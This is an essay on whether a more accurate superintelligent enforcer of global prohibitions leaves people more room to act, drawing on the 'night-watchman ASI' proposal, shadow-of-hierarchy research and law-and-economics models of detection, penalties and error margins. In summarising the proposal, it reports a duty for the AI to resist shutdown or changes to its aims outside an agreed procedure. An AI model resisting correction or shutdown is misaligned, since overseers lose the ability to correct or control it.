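# Whether a more accurate superintelligent enforcer leaves people more room to act

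## A limited enforcer and the conduct it discourages

A backstop enforcer is a hypothetical AI system that could stop any person, company or state from breaking a short list of global prohibitions, and that is meant to leave everything else alone. The list might ban releasing engineered viruses or invading a neighbouring country. Most proposals of this kind assume a superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than people at nearly every intellectual task, since a weaker system could hardly hold every government to the rules. They also assume that engineers have solved the alignment problem, so the system reliably pursues the aims its makers gave it.

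A limited enforcer is appealing because it would protect humanity against a few disasters and leave people to arrange the rest of life themselves. But it might also affect what people do there, because they tend to keep some distance from a rule. A driver who distrusts the speed cameras, for example, does 45 where the limit is 50. An enforcer that no army could resist might similarly lead scientists, negotiators and governments to avoid conduct it allows. Economists of law enforcement and critics of perfect enforcement have reached opposite conclusions about whether a more accurate enforcer would weaken this effect.

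### The night watchman

One of the more concrete proposals is *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future*, a post by an alignment researcher on the forum LessWrong (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence). The name comes from the night-watchman state, an idea which the philosopher Robert Nozick popularised. Such a government only protects people from violence and theft, and keeps the monopoly on force it needs to do so. The post applies this idea to the whole world.

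The setting is a race. The United States and China are both close to superintelligence, war looks possible, and people expect the step from mostly human decisions to superintelligent machines to take a year or two. Alignment is more or less solved. The two powers might then agree by treaty to build one system together, with these duties:

- Keep the peace, which means stopping invasions, genocides and large-scale bioterrorism.
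- Observe the world closely enough to do so, with as little intrusion as possible.
- Prevent rival superintelligences, either by stopping the training runs that might produce them or by auditing the systems that come out.
- Resist attempts to shut it down or change its aims, unless they follow a procedure that the founders agreed in advance.
- Stop premature claims to space. If Singapore bought the title to a large part of the reachable universe today and sent out probes, the system would hold the probes back.
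- Prevent other kinds of permanent lock-in, such as an authoritarian regime that uses AI to make itself irremovable.
- Prevent underhanded negotiating tactics, extortion above all.

The system would mostly work by warning. If it saw Russia preparing to invade Poland, it would tell Russia that it had noticed and that the invasion would fail because the system was much stronger. A rational government would back off. If Russia went ahead anyway, the system would destroy Russia's weapons without injuring people. National police and courts would still handle one-off murders, small disputes and other ordinary crime. A panel, or a procedure written into the system, would settle doubtful cases, and a consensus of the major powers could amend the system's duties or retire it. The author accepts, with regret, that getting China to sign may require an exemption for a Chinese invasion of Taiwan.

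The list has only seven duties, but some of them are broad. The post's example of an underhanded tactic is the United States telling Muslim countries that Americans will draw pictures of Muhammad unless those countries sign a deal. One commenter replied that most negotiating tactics are underhanded in some sense, because they work through leverage. If that is right, a diplomat with lawful leverage has to guess whether the enforcer would count it as underhanded, and may decide not to use it. Another commenter preferred to limit the enforcer to stopping rival AI systems and self-replicating weapons such as engineered viruses, because general peacekeeping is far more difficult. Another reader could not picture a machine that is "in charge of the world, but also really chill".

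That disbelief predates the post because the idea does too. In 2001 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky sketched a "Sysop", a superintelligence that would act like an operating system for the physical world and block any action by one person against another without the other's consent. In 2012 the AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed an "AI Nanny", a system somewhat smarter than people that would watch the whole planet and hold back dangerous technologies for a limited time, until humanity better understood the consequences. Goertzel's nanny has a much broader remit. The night watchman comes closer to a pure backstop, and is the better test of whether a powerful enforcer can also be unobtrusive.

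### What political scientists mean by a shadow

Political scientists have long known that a power can shape conduct without ever being used. In *Die Handlungsfähigkeit des Staates am Ende des zwanzigsten Jahrhunderts* ("The State's Capacity to Act at the End of the Twentieth Century"), Fritz Scharpf (1991) described "Verhandlungen im Schatten der Hierarchie", or negotiations in the shadow of hierarchy. In these talks, the state could impose a decision if it had to, but would much rather reach an agreement, because it lacks information or wants to avoid a political fight. Even if the state never imposes anything, the possibility that it could means that stubborn haggling no longer helps and constructive proposals carry more weight.

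The observation behind the phrase comes from offices. Kazama (風間, 2021), in *ガバナンス・ネットワークと「ヒエラルキーの影」*, a Japanese survey of the idea, traces it to a study of German federal ministries that Scharpf carried out with Renate Mayntz in the 1970s. Departments in conflict usually settled matters among themselves, and they did so more easily because either side could appeal to a common superior. The superior's authority worked like a fleet that stays in harbour and still constrains the enemy. (Kazama dates the phrase itself to a 1993 paper, but the 1991 article already has it.)

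Later work extended the idea from ministries to industry. Héritier and Eckert (2008), in *New Modes of Governance in the Shadow of Hierarchy*, studied environmental self-regulation in the European paper and PVC industries and found that the threat of legislation made firms willing to regulate themselves. According to Héritier and Lehmkuhl's summary in *The Shadow of Hierarchy and New Modes of Governance*, putting such schemes into practice also required at least a weak threat of this kind, and monitoring by campaign groups was no substitute.

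All these shadows belong to governments that might not carry out their threats. Héritier and Lehmkuhl point out that a firm's response depends on how likely it thinks legislators are to follow through. Börzel (2010) concludes in *Governance with/out Government* that weak states, which most need others to cooperate, give them the least reason to. Kazama reports that another political scientist, Töller, called the shadow a mere metaphor because it presupposes a state that can step in whenever it likes, when governments often turn to voluntary schemes because they can't. That criticism is fair in the case of the paper industry. But a superintelligent enforcer would come much closer to having that ability than any government has, at least for the items on its list.

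Scharpf's shadow mostly helps the state, since the parties end up near the result it sought. A firm that adopts recycling targets to forestall a law, for example, is doing what the legislators hoped. A backstop enforcer has no goals for conduct outside its list of prohibitions, so any effect it has there is a by-product. From here on, "shadow" therefore refers only to conduct that the enforcer does not forbid but that people give up or change because the enforcer exists.

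Some of the shadow in this narrower sense has nothing to do with mistakes and would remain even if the enforcer never made any. One reader of the night-watchman post observed that war is now the last resort behind every negotiation between states. If the enforcer rules war out, much depends on what replaces it. Two countries negotiating over fishing rights may reach a different settlement once neither can threaten force, even though fishing is not on the list.

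Accuracy affects a different part of the shadow, the lawful things people avoid because the enforcer might mistake them for violators. Their safety margin is the distance they keep from the forbidden line for this reason.

### A laboratory under the ban

Suppose the enforcer's list includes a ban on making pandemic-capable pathogens, meaning microbes that can spread from person to person worldwide and cause serious disease. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Nick Bostrom worried that advances in do-it-yourself biology might one day let anybody with basic training kill millions. His milder remedies included background checks and monitoring for staff in some kinds of laboratory, and having a few closely watched companies make DNA to order so that nobody needed a private synthesis machine. His stronger remedy was worldwide real-time surveillance.

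Suppose a university laboratory that works on respiratory viruses is at first monitored by an enforcer of middling quality. The enforcer reads the laboratory's purchase orders and written records and inspects some of its experiments.

The head of the laboratory wants to study a weakened relative of a dangerous virus to learn which variants a vaccine should cover. The weakened strain cannot spread among people, and nothing in the plan would change that. The experiment is lawful, but a team building something forbidden might order from the same suppliers and keep similar notes. If the enforcer confuses the two, it will seize the samples and close the building, and sorting out the mistake may take a year. The head thinks the risk is small, but eleven people's salaries depend on the laboratory, so the head chooses a duller project, though no rule requires the change. The vaccine study is part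 of the enforcer's shadow, the lawful conduct that people avoid because they keep a safety margin between their work and anything the enforcer might mistake for a violation.

Suppose a postdoctoral researcher takes an approved experiment one step further than the ban allows, to see whether a worrying result holds up, and it does. The researcher destroys the material, writes up only the approved part, and tells nobody. The enforcer reads the write-up and finds nothing wrong. This is a case of slack, which is forbidden conduct that in practice goes undetected or unpunished. A better enforcer would have taken away the researcher's room to do this. But slack is not always worth having, since this is the sort of conduct the ban exists to prevent.

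### Detecting, judging and predicting

People use an enforcer's "accuracy" to mean at least three abilities, and improving one can have the opposite effect on the laboratory from improving another.

Detection is finding out that an act took place. The enforcer failed to detect the postdoctoral researcher's extra step, which left no trace in the records it read. Judging is deciding whether a detected act breaks the rule. An enforcer can misjudge a lawful act as a violation, which is a false positive, or a violation as lawful, which is a false negative. The head of the laboratory feared a false positive.

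Suppose the laboratories under the ban together run 10,000 experiments a year, 10 of which are violations. The enforcer inspects 3,000 experiments at random, wrongly condemning 1 percent of the lawful ones it inspects and wrongly clearing 10 percent of the violations. In an average year it catches 2.7 violations and accuses about 30 innocent teams. Of the 7.3 violations that escape, 7 escape because the enforcer never inspected them, so slack in this example comes almost entirely from limited detection rather than errors of judgment.

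If the enforcer inspects everything but judges no better than before, it catches 9 violations out of 10 and accuses about 100 innocent teams. About 8 in 100 accusations are correct, the same as before, but the risk that a lawful experiment leads to an accusation has risen from 0.3 percent to 1 percent. The head of our laboratory therefore has more reason than before to stay away from the vaccine study. If the enforcer's judgement then improves so that it accuses only one lawful experiment in 10,000, it still catches 9 violations but accuses a single innocent team. The safety margin, which widened when the enforcer inspected more without judging better, narrows again.

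How well an enforcer judges acts can vary separately from how many it inspects, so "accuracy" on its own will mean only how well it tells violations from lawful acts.

The remaining ability is prediction, which means telling that somebody will commit a violation before they do it. A court that sentences people for completed crimes can manage without prediction, but a backstop enforcer needs it because punishing someone for causing a pandemic does little good. Its main tool has to be interdiction, which means stopping an act before it is complete. The warning to Russia was a prediction of this kind, since Russia had not yet invaded anybody. Tanks near a border can mean an invasion or an exercise, and the government that sent them may not have decided which. Predicting an act is therefore hard in a way that judging a completed one is not, because the person planning it may still change their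 mind. An enforcer could judge every finished experiment correctly and still shut down the vaccine study at the ordering stage because of a wrong forecast.

### Room, margin and slack

The laboratory's situation can now be put as a sum. Call a person's practical room everything they can in fact do without the enforcer stopping or punishing them, and without fear of the enforcer holding them back. Then

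practical room = what is permitted − the safety margin + slack

or, in letters, R = P − M + S. Here M stands for the permitted conduct that lies within the distance a person keeps from the line, and S for the forbidden conduct they can get away with. The two do not cancel out, because they usually concern different acts. The vaccine study went into M because it was visible and looked suspicious. The extra step went into S because it was invisible.

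If the enforcer gets better at both detection and judgement while the rule stays the same, P doesn't change, but M and S both fall. The margin M falls because lawful acts are less likely to bring trouble, and the slack S falls because violations are less likely to escape. A smaller margin gives the person more room and a smaller slack gives them less, so their room grows only if M falls by more than S does. The sum alone doesn't determine which falls more.

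Suppose two laboratories each have 100 projects that they would pursue if there were no enforcer, and the ban permits 95 of them. The cautious laboratory drops 12 lawful projects for fear of being misunderstood and gets away with one forbidden project, so its room to act is 95 − 12 + 1 = 84 projects. The bold one drops one lawful project and gets away with four forbidden ones, which gives 95 − 1 + 4 = 98. If both were under an enforcer that saw everything and never erred, and both believed this about it, neither would drop a lawful project or get away with a forbidden one. Each would then have 95 projects, a gain of 11 for the cautious laboratory and a loss of three for the bold one.

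The clause about belief matters because people set their safety margins by how often they think the enforcer errs. A flawless enforcer that nobody trusted would leave the cautious laboratory more or less where it was. The counting is also crude. It gives a vaccine study and a secret breach the same weight, though most people would happily give up several secret breaches for one vaccine study. And it leaves out unsettled cases, where the rule gives no determinate answer even when all the facts are known. Slack and unsettled cases together make up the grey zone around a rule, and seeing the facts more accurately does not obviously help with the unsettled cases.

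The sum does show where the dispute lies. One side relies on a prediction from the economics of law enforcement. People give up lawful conduct near a rule's limit largely because enforcers make mistakes, and because harsh penalties, which make up for poor detection, make those mistakes more harmful. An enforcer that detects more violations and makes fewer mistakes can be lenient, so people can act right up to the limit without worry. On this view, M is large today, and a superintelligent enforcer would shrink it until little remained. The head of the laboratory would then run the vaccine study.

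Critics of perfect enforcement predict the reverse. In their view, people have never lived by the letter of their rules, and much of their freedom consists of violations that nobody notices or that officials let pass. They therefore think that S is large and that an accurate enforcer would remove it, leaving everyone with exactly what the rule permits, however badly the rule is written. Both sides can agree that a perfectly accurate and perfectly trusted enforcer would make R equal to P. They disagree about whether R is now larger or smaller than P.

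## Detection and the size of penalties

The prediction that an accurate enforcer could be lenient goes back to the claim that people care more about the chance of getting caught than about the punishment that follows. Cesare Beccaria wrote in *Of Crimes and Punishments* (1764) that "crimes are more effectually prevented by the certainty than the severity of punishment." He thought people fear even a small evil if they can't avoid it, while the hope of escape weakens their fear of a large one. He concluded that a punishment only has to outweigh what the offender expects to gain, after allowing for the chance that it never comes, and he considered anything harsher tyrannical.

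The English philosopher Jeremy Bentham set out rules for the size of punishments in *Of the Proportion Between Punishments and Offences*, a chapter of his 1789 treatise on morals and legislation. An offender usually gets the profit immediately and with certainty, while the punishment comes later and may not come at all. So Bentham's seventh rule is that a punishment must be larger the less certain it is. His fifth rule is that it must never be larger than necessary. Together, these rules imply that a legislator who makes punishment more certain should also make it milder. Bentham also allowed for undiscovered offences. Someone caught passing false coins has probably done so many times before, so the punishment must outweigh the profit from those earlier occasions too.

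### The fine that makes up for poor detection

Economists later wrote Bentham's seventh rule as an equation. Suppose a person is deciding whether to commit an act that would bring them a gain g and do other people harm worth h. The enforcer detects the act with probability p and then charges a fine f. Suppose also that the person is risk neutral, which means that a one in five chance of losing 500 bothers them exactly as much as a certain loss of 100. They will go ahead if the gain exceeds the fine they expect to pay, that is, if g > pf. From society's point of view the act is worthwhile only if the gain exceeds the harm, or g > h. The two conditions coincide when pf = h, so the right fine is

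f = h/p.

If the harm is 100 and the enforcer detects one violation in five, the fine has to be 500 for the expected fine to equal the harm. If it detects 99 in 100, a fine of about 101 is enough.

A fine of this kind works as a price. Polinsky and Shavell (2005), in *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law*, give the example of a firm that can either pour its waste into the environment or pay to have it carted to a disposal site. If the expected fine equals the damage, the firm pollutes only when disposal would cost more than the damage. The aim in this model is to prevent only the violations that do more harm than good.

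Enforcers also make mistakes about the people they examine. Polinsky and Shavell write εA for the probability that the enforcer examines a violator and wrongly lets them off, and εC for the probability that it examines a lawful person and wrongly condemns them. Their example is a police force that stops drivers at random and tests their blood for alcohol, using a test that sometimes reads too low and sometimes too high. A drunk driver expects to pay p(1 − εA)f. A sober one expects to pay pεCf, because the police may stop them too and the test may be wrong. Driving drunk therefore adds only the difference, (1 − εA − εC)pf, to what a driver expects to pay. Setting that difference equal to the harm gives

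f = h / [(1 − εA − εC)p].

Condemning the innocent weakens deterrence, just as letting off the guilty does. Polinsky and Shavell credit this less obvious point to the economist Ivan Png. A driver who may be fined even when sober saves less by staying sober. If a test fails sober and drunk drivers equally often, no fine, however large, gives anyone a reason to stay sober. (This assumes that people choose only whether to break the rule. If they can also choose how far to keep from the line, the fear of being wrongly penalised may make them too careful.) Spending on more accurate judgement can therefore partly replace spending on more inspectors. In *Accuracy in the Determination of Liability*, Kaplow and Shavell (1992) added accuracy to the same model to study how reducing errors changes the best probability and size of sanctions.

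The table compares a mediocre enforcer with a very good one for an act that does harm worth 100. The mediocre enforcer detects 20 percent of violations, lets off 20 percent of the violators it examines and condemns 10 percent of the lawful people it examines. The very good one detects 99 percent of violations and makes each kind of mistake half a percent of the time. Each of the two middle rows improves only one thing.

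| Enforcer | p | εA | εC | Fine needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mediocre | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 714 |
| Better judgement only | 0.2 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 505 |
| Better detection only | 0.99 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 144 |
| Better at both | 0.99 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 102 |

The fine falls to a seventh of its former size, mostly because the enforcer detects more violations. An enforcer that judged almost perfectly but still missed four violations in five would need a fine of 505. The economists' argument for lighter penalties therefore depends mainly on better detection. But better judgement matters more to lawful people, whose expected loss from mistaken fines falls from about 14 to about 0.5.

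Actual penalties are often much lower than the fine an ideal legislator would choose. Polinsky and Shavell report that US tax authorities audited 1.7 percent of individual returns in 1995, and that the usual penalty for underpayment was 20 percent on top of the tax owed. A person who underpaid by a dollar could therefore expect to pay about two cents. If the harm is the missing dollar, the formula calls for a payment of about 59 dollars. Drunk drivers faced an expected fine of $12.82 for an expected harm of $47.77, in 1986 prices. By contrast, Polinsky and Shavell think that sentences for theft typically outweigh the harm.

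If the authorities audited every tax return and never made a mistake, the $1.20 they already charge for each dollar evaded would be only slightly too high. The evader's expected payment per dollar, however, would rise from two cents to $1.20. Where penalties have never made up for poor detection, better detection would therefore mostly reduce people's room to break the rules. People would gain more from lighter penalties in places where today's penalties are harsh.

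### Whether cheap detection makes penalties light

The formula takes the chance of detection as given. Gary Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, first published in 1968, let the authorities choose it. Policing costs money, while fines cost society almost nothing because the money only changes hands, so the authorities have a reason to detect few violations and set high fines. Polinsky and Shavell (1998), in *Public Enforcement of Law*, give a numerical example. Suppose an act does $1,000 of harm, and the authorities detect a quarter of violations and charge $4,000. They could raise the fine to $10,000 and detect only a tenth. The expected fine is still $1,000, so people behave as before, and the state saves on police. The state can keep raising the fine and reducing detection until the fine takes everything the offender owns.

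Becker's argument for harsh penalties depends on detection being expensive. He also found that cheaper and better police technology lowers the optimal level of punishment, and he suggested that this might be why punishments had grown milder as policing improved. If catching and convicting people cost nothing, the authorities could do it every time, and the fine would equal the harm. A superintelligent enforcer that could watch the whole world at little extra cost would be close to that case.

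Free detection alone gives the authorities no reason to prefer mild penalties to harsh ones, because a certain fine of 100 and a one percent chance of a fine of 10,000 are equivalent to a risk-neutral person. For mild penalties to be better, severity must have a drawback of its own. The usual candidate is risk aversion, since most people would much rather lose 100 for sure than run a small risk of ruin. Polinsky and Shavell point out that if people dislike risk and detection costs nothing, the best policy is to detect every violation and set the fine equal to the harm.

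Two further arguments for moderate penalties don't depend on attitudes to risk. First, a person who already faces the worst penalty has no reason to stop. A kidnapper who expects the maximum sentence anyway loses nothing more by killing the victim. Beccaria observed that very severe punishments lead people to commit new crimes to escape punishment for the first. Second, a single enforcement effort often covers many offences. A police officer parked by the road will notice littering as well as speeding. If society needs many officers to deter the worst offences, it will also detect minor ones often and can punish them lightly. Similarly, a system that watched closely enough to find a hidden virus laboratory would rarely miss a lesser breach of its rules, so it wouldn't need a harsh penalty to deter one.

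Becker also argued that Bentham's seventh rule holds if the chance of conviction is fixed. When the authorities choose both the chance of conviction and the size of the punishment, the two often rise together, because a more damaging offence justifies more of both. In American figures for 1960, both rose with the seriousness of the crime. State prisoners convicted of murder served about ten years before their first release, while those convicted of larceny served about 20 months. A backstop enforcer deals only with the gravest acts. Better detection would lower the penalty needed for each of them, but their seriousness would push it up, and the theory does not guarantee that the resulting penalty would be mild in absolute terms.

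So far the penalty has been a price that people may choose to pay, but most prohibitions work differently. Under what Polinsky and Shavell call a fault-based rule, the authorities punish only people who fall short of some standard. Suppose a precaution that costs $700 would prevent $1,000 of harm, and the authorities detect a quarter of the people who fail to take it. Any fine above $2,800, whether $4,000 or $40,000, makes the precaution the cheaper choice. If the authorities detected 99 percent of failures, any fine above about $707 would be enough.

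If the authorities never make mistakes, everyone who weighs the consequences takes the required precaution and nobody is punished. Threatening a severe penalty then does no more harm than threatening a mild one, because neither is imposed. The cheapest way to enforce such a rule is to threaten the highest possible sanction and inspect as seldom as deterrence allows. Better detection thus permits lighter penalties under a prohibition without requiring them. Perfect judgement even removes one of the best arguments against cruel penalties, that they sometimes fall on the innocent. Designers who want a backstop enforcer to be lenient will have to write leniency into its rules rather than rely on its accuracy.

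They would have a good reason to do so if the enforcer was very accurate but not perfect. In the virus laboratory example, an enforcer that condemned only one lawful experiment in 10,000 still accused one innocent team a year. A month's suspension would harm that team far less than life in prison.

### Four attempts to make detection surer

The formulas assume that people notice the chance of detection and respond to it. One well-known attempt to use that response is Hawaii's Opportunity Probation with Enforcement (HOPE), which Judge Steven Alm started in Honolulu in 2004 with three dozen people on probation. Probation is a sentence served outside prison on conditions such as staying off drugs. Before HOPE, officers rarely tested people, results came back slowly, and most violations had no consequences until a judge lost patience and sent somebody to prison for months or years. HOPE began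 with a hearing at which a judge explained what would happen after a violation. Officers then tested people at random. Anybody who failed a test or missed an appointment faced immediate arrest and typically a few days in jail, with longer stays for repeated violations.

*Managing Drug Involved Probationers with Swift and Certain Sanctions* (Hawken and Kleiman, 2009) evaluated the programme. Its study of the pilot compared 940 HOPE participants with only 77 people on ordinary probation, according to a summary by the National Institute of Justice, the research agency of the US Justice Department. The randomised trial that followed is better evidence. Over one year, police arrested 21 percent of the HOPE group for new crimes, against 47 percent of the group on ordinary probation. Although punishment was much more certain under HOPE, courts sentenced its participants to an average of 138 days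 of incarceration, against 267 days for the others, as the National Institute of Justice reported.

The judges' sentencing in HOPE bears most closely on Beccaria's claim. The judges first handed out jail terms of different lengths, but their sentences became more alike after they learned that the length of the term made no difference to how often people broke the rules afterwards. Nobody assigned the terms at random, so this is weaker evidence than the trial itself, but it fits the view that the extra days achieved little. HOPE can't show that certainty alone produced its results, because sanctions also came faster. Hawken and Kleiman argue that speed matters because crime attracts impulsive people who care little about distant consequences.

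In 2016, Pamela Lattimore and colleagues reported on a larger trial that did not repeat this success. It randomly assigned more than 1,500 people in four counties, in Arkansas, Massachusetts, Oregon and Texas, to a programme modelled on HOPE or to ordinary probation. Over an average of about 21 months, the programme did not significantly reduce arrests overall, though arrests for drug offences fell. One possible reason is that frequent tests made drug use almost certain to be detected but did not make burglary any easier to detect. That doesn't explain why arrests fell so sharply in Hawaii. The safest reading is that people respond to surer punishment for the conduct it covers, and that hopes of a wider improvement in behaviour were too high.

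Denmark made a cleaner change in detection in 2005, when it let the police keep DNA from a much larger group of accused people. Anne Sofie Tegner Anker, Jennifer Doleac and Rasmus Landersø compared people charged before and after the reform. They estimated that registration reduced reoffending over the following year by up to 42 percent, and that a 1 percent rise in the probability of detection reduced crime by more than 2 percent. By this estimate, raising detection from 20 percent to 22 percent would cut crime in this group by around a fifth. Registration also makes repeat offenders easier to catch, which by itself would raise the number of recorded offences, so the researchers had to separate that effect from the change in behaviour. The reform didn't change sentences, so it doesn't show whether harsher ones would have reduced crime as much. The estimate also applies only to people the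 police had already charged.

A Danish tax experiment run by Henrik Kleven and colleagues compares strong and weak detection under the same tax law. The researchers drew a representative sample of more than 40,000 taxpayers, and the tax authority thoroughly audited a randomly chosen half. The following year it sent letters threatening an audit to randomly chosen people in both halves. Employers and banks report most Danish income directly to the authority, so it will almost certainly notice if a taxpayer understates that income. People evaded tax on well under 1 percent of this income, but on roughly two fifths of the income that only they reported. The audits and letters led people to declare more self-reported income, but made no difference to what they declared of the income the authority already knew about.

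The tax authority knew most of these Danes' wages before they declared them, so they weren't weighing up a penalty. Kleven and colleagues' title asks whether taxpayers are "unwilling or unable to cheat", and their results suggest that inability explains a good deal of the compliance. This supports the idea that near-certain detection can make harsh penalties unnecessary, but it also shows that such detection works by removing an opportunity people would otherwise take.

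New York City's school-zone speed cameras are an example of how a very small penalty can accompany a large change. The fine is $50, goes to the owner of the car, and adds no points to anyone's licence. According to the city's transportation department, speeding at fixed camera sites had fallen by more than 70 percent by the end of 2020. That figure is weaker evidence than the Danish results, because it comes from the agency that runs the cameras, lacks a randomised comparison, and covers only places where drivers learn to expect cameras. The cameras also ticket only cars that exceed the limit by more than 10 miles an hour. The low fine and this tolerance both reduce the reasons for keeping a safety margin, but the legislature chose them, and neither follows from the cameras' accuracy.

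### Stopping the act instead of pricing it

People can pay for speeding and unpaid taxes after the event, but not for the acts on a backstop enforcer's list. A laboratory might release an engineered virus that kills a million people. If each death counts as $10 million of harm and the chance of detection is 99 percent, the formula gives a fine of about $10.1 trillion, which no laboratory could pay.

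Polinsky and Shavell discuss a partial remedy for offenders with too little money, which is to punish the dangerous act instead of the resulting harm. If a substandard chemical tank has a 10 percent chance of bursting and doing $10 million of damage, the state can charge the owner $1 million for using the tank, whether or not it bursts. The owner may be able to pay that. But an experiment with a one in a thousand chance of starting the pandemic would still call for a fine of $10 billion. Prison doesn't solve the problem either, since a life sentence does little to deter somebody who expects to die in the attack.

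For acts like these, even the economic theory supports preventing them rather than pricing them with fines. Becker noted that if an offence always does more harm than it brings gain, and enforcement costs nothing, the best number of offences is zero.

A small change to the model shows what happens to penalties then. Suppose the enforcer stops an attempt with probability q, and that a person whom it stops gains nothing and pays a penalty f. The attempt is worth making only if (1 − q)g > qf. A penalty of

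f = g(1 − q)/q

is therefore enough to discourage it. For a gain of 100, the penalty has to be 400 if the enforcer stops one attempt in five, and about 1 if it stops 99 in 100. An enforcer that stopped every attempt would need no penalty at all. The fine h/p never falls below the harm, but this penalty can fall to nothing, because someone who is bound to fail has no reason to try. For people who calculate, the case for leniency is therefore stronger under interdiction than under fines. Some people don't calculate, or want the attention that even a failed attack would bring. A penalty might still matter to them, but the enforcer doesn't depend on it to prevent the disaster.

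Interdiction, however, removes the option of breaking a rule and paying the fine. A person who stands to gain 130 from breaking a rule can pay a fine of 100 and still come out ahead, and society gains too, but interdiction prevents this. That is no loss with engineered pandemics, because nobody could gain enough to outweigh the harm. It might be a loss with the broader duties on the night watchman's list. A small country might use an underhanded threat to make a neighbour lift a blockade on medicines, and do far more good than harm. The country could pay a fine, but if the enforcer stops the threat, the country can't act on its judgement that the rule is wrong in this case, however valuable it is to be able to disobey.

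A lower penalty also does little for a lawful person whom the enforcer stops by mistake. The head of the virus laboratory worried about losing the samples and the building, not about a fine. The interdiction itself would cause those losses, so abolishing every penalty would not remove the worry.

Better detection can let the enforcer wait longer before stepping in. Suppose that a banned virus takes 12 weeks to make, that the enforcer can stop the work the moment it notices, and that it must not miss more than one such project in a thousand. If it has an even chance of noticing each week, it needs ten weeks of chances, since 0.5 multiplied by itself ten times is just under 0.001, so it must be ready to act on what it sees from week three. If it would notice 99 times in 100 each week, the last two weeks are enough. The banned project and the vaccine study may involve the same suppliers and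 much the same notes in week three, but they probably look quite different by week 11. An enforcer that can wait until then has much less reason to interrupt the vaccine study, and if it judges well enough to know which step is dangerous, it can stop that step and leave the building open.

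## Errors and the lawful conduct they deter

The formulas for fines give a first estimate of how much lawful conduct people give up for fear of mistakes, as the head of the virus laboratory gave up the vaccine study. In the earlier example of an act that does 100 in harm, a lawful person's expected fine, pεCf, was about 14.3 under the mediocre enforcer, whose fine was 714, and about 0.5 under the very good one.

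Putting the formula for the fine into this expression gives

pεCf = hεC / (1 − εA − εC).

The chance of detection, p, cancels out because an enforcer that examines more people can lower its fine in proportion. A lawful person then faces more examinations but loses less from each mistake. Only better judgement reduces the burden on lawful people. If the enforcer detected 99 percent of violations but judged no better and kept the old fine of 714, a lawful person's expected fine would rise to about 71.

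These expected fines matter because a lawful person can also stay out of the activity. Ivan Png examined this in *Optimal Subsidies and Damages in the Presence of Judicial Error* (1986). Suppose 1,000 people each have a lawful project, with gains spread evenly between 0 and 100. Under the mediocre enforcer, the 143 people who would gain less than 14.3 give up, losing about 1,020 in total gains. Under the very good enforcer, five people give up, and the loss is about 1.3. The loss shrinks much faster than the number of people who give up, because those who still give up would have gained very little.

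Png proposed subsidising the activity as well as penalising violations. If the state paid 14.3 to everyone who took part, lawful people would on average get back what mistakes cost them. Violators, who expect to pay 114.3, would pay a net 100, equal to the harm. A backstop enforcer could similarly pay laboratories for the disruption its false alarms cause.

### How far people keep from the line

People who stay in an activity can protect themselves by taking more care than the rule demands. Calfee and Craswell (1985), in *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards*, modelled people who don't know exactly where a court will set the standard, but who can slightly lower their chance of a penalty with each extra bit of care. They noted that random errors in measuring conduct affect how much care people take at the margin, just as uncertainty about the standard does, so their reasoning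 also applies to an enforcer with a clear rule but imprecise measurements.

Suppose a rule requires a laboratory to take at least 10 units of care, and each unit costs it 1. The enforcer measures the laboratory's care with an error that follows a bell curve (a normal distribution) with a spread, or standard deviation, of σ. If the measurement comes out below 10, the laboratory loses D. A laboratory that takes x units of care then expects a total cost of

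x + D·Φ((10 − x)/σ),

where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below z. An extra unit of care costs 1 and reduces the expected penalty by (D/σ)·φ((x − 10)/σ), where φ is the height of the standard bell curve. The laboratory does best to add care until the two are equal. Solving for the safety margin, m = x − 10, gives

m = σ√(2 ln(D/(σ√(2π)))).

| Spread of the error (σ) | Margin if D = 20 | Margin if D = 1,000 |
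|---|---|---|
| 8 | takes no care | 22.4 |
| 4 | 4.70 | 12.1 |
| 2 | 3.33 | 6.51 |
| 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.41 |
| 0.01 | 0.037 | 0.046 |

With a penalty of 20, the margin adds a third to what a laboratory gives up by obeying the rule when σ = 2, and less than half a percent when σ = 0.01. The margin shrinks a little more slowly than the error, because a laboratory stays more standard deviations from the line when each one requires it to give up less. It keeps 1.7 standard deviations away at σ = 2 and 3.7 at σ = 0.01.

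A harsh penalty matters much less when the enforcer is accurate. Raising the penalty D from 20 to 1,000 nearly doubles the margin at σ = 2, but adds only 0.009 units of care at σ = 0.01. Lowering the penalty without improving accuracy achieves little here. At σ = 2, a laboratory still keeps a margin of 2.87 when the penalty is 14, and it stops complying when the penalty is below about 13.9.

The top row of the table is the main exception to the rule that accuracy shrinks the margin. With σ = 8 and D = 20, the measurement is so poor that extra care always costs more than it saves, so the laboratory takes no care and expects to lose 17.9. When σ falls to about 6, the laboratory starts to comply, and its margin then grows to a peak of about 4.8 before it shrinks. In the sum R = P − M + S, the early improvement removes slack and creates a margin, and both changes reduce the laboratory's room.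 Its expected cost does fall, to 17.1 at σ = 4. Raskolnikov (2017), in *Probabilistic Compliance*, similarly found that less uncertainty about legal standards tends to make people both more compliant and better off.

Some of the margin may be worth keeping. If care costs one laboratory half as much as another, the formula gives the lower-cost laboratory a margin of 4.08 instead of 3.33 at σ = 2 and D = 20. As the errors approach zero, both laboratories settle at exactly 10. Bubb and Dari-Mattiacci (2024), in *Differentiation Through Legal Uncertainty*, argue that uncertainty can be useful because a single standard can't fit everyone, and an uncertain one lets people with low costs take more care and people with high costs take less. If extra containment prevents accidents, an enforcer that measured it perfectly would remove one reason for laboratories to provide it.

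It is hard to say how large these margins are in practice. *Legal Error* (Schwartz, 1998), a survey of this literature, concludes that people will usually take too much care unless errors vary greatly, but also that there was no evidence on how often courts err or how people respond. Medicine offers some evidence on how people respond. In a 2003 survey of 824 specialist doctors in Pennsylvania by David Studdert and colleagues, 93 percent said they practised defensive medicine, for example by ordering tests mainly to protect themselves from lawsuits. About 42 percent said they had cut back their practice in the previous three years by giving up risky procedures or avoiding difficult patients. The survey probably overstates how common this is in ordinary times, because the doctors were describing their own behaviour while insurance premiums were soaring.

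### The jump at the line

The laboratory keeps a margin because its loss jumps from nothing to D as soon as the measurement drops below 10. Calfee and Craswell traced excessive care to this jump. Crossing the line even slightly brings a large loss, so people have reason to take extra care to avoid it. They also showed that excessive care can occur even when errors are balanced, with as many verdicts too strict as too lenient. Earlier writers had assumed that such errors would cancel out.

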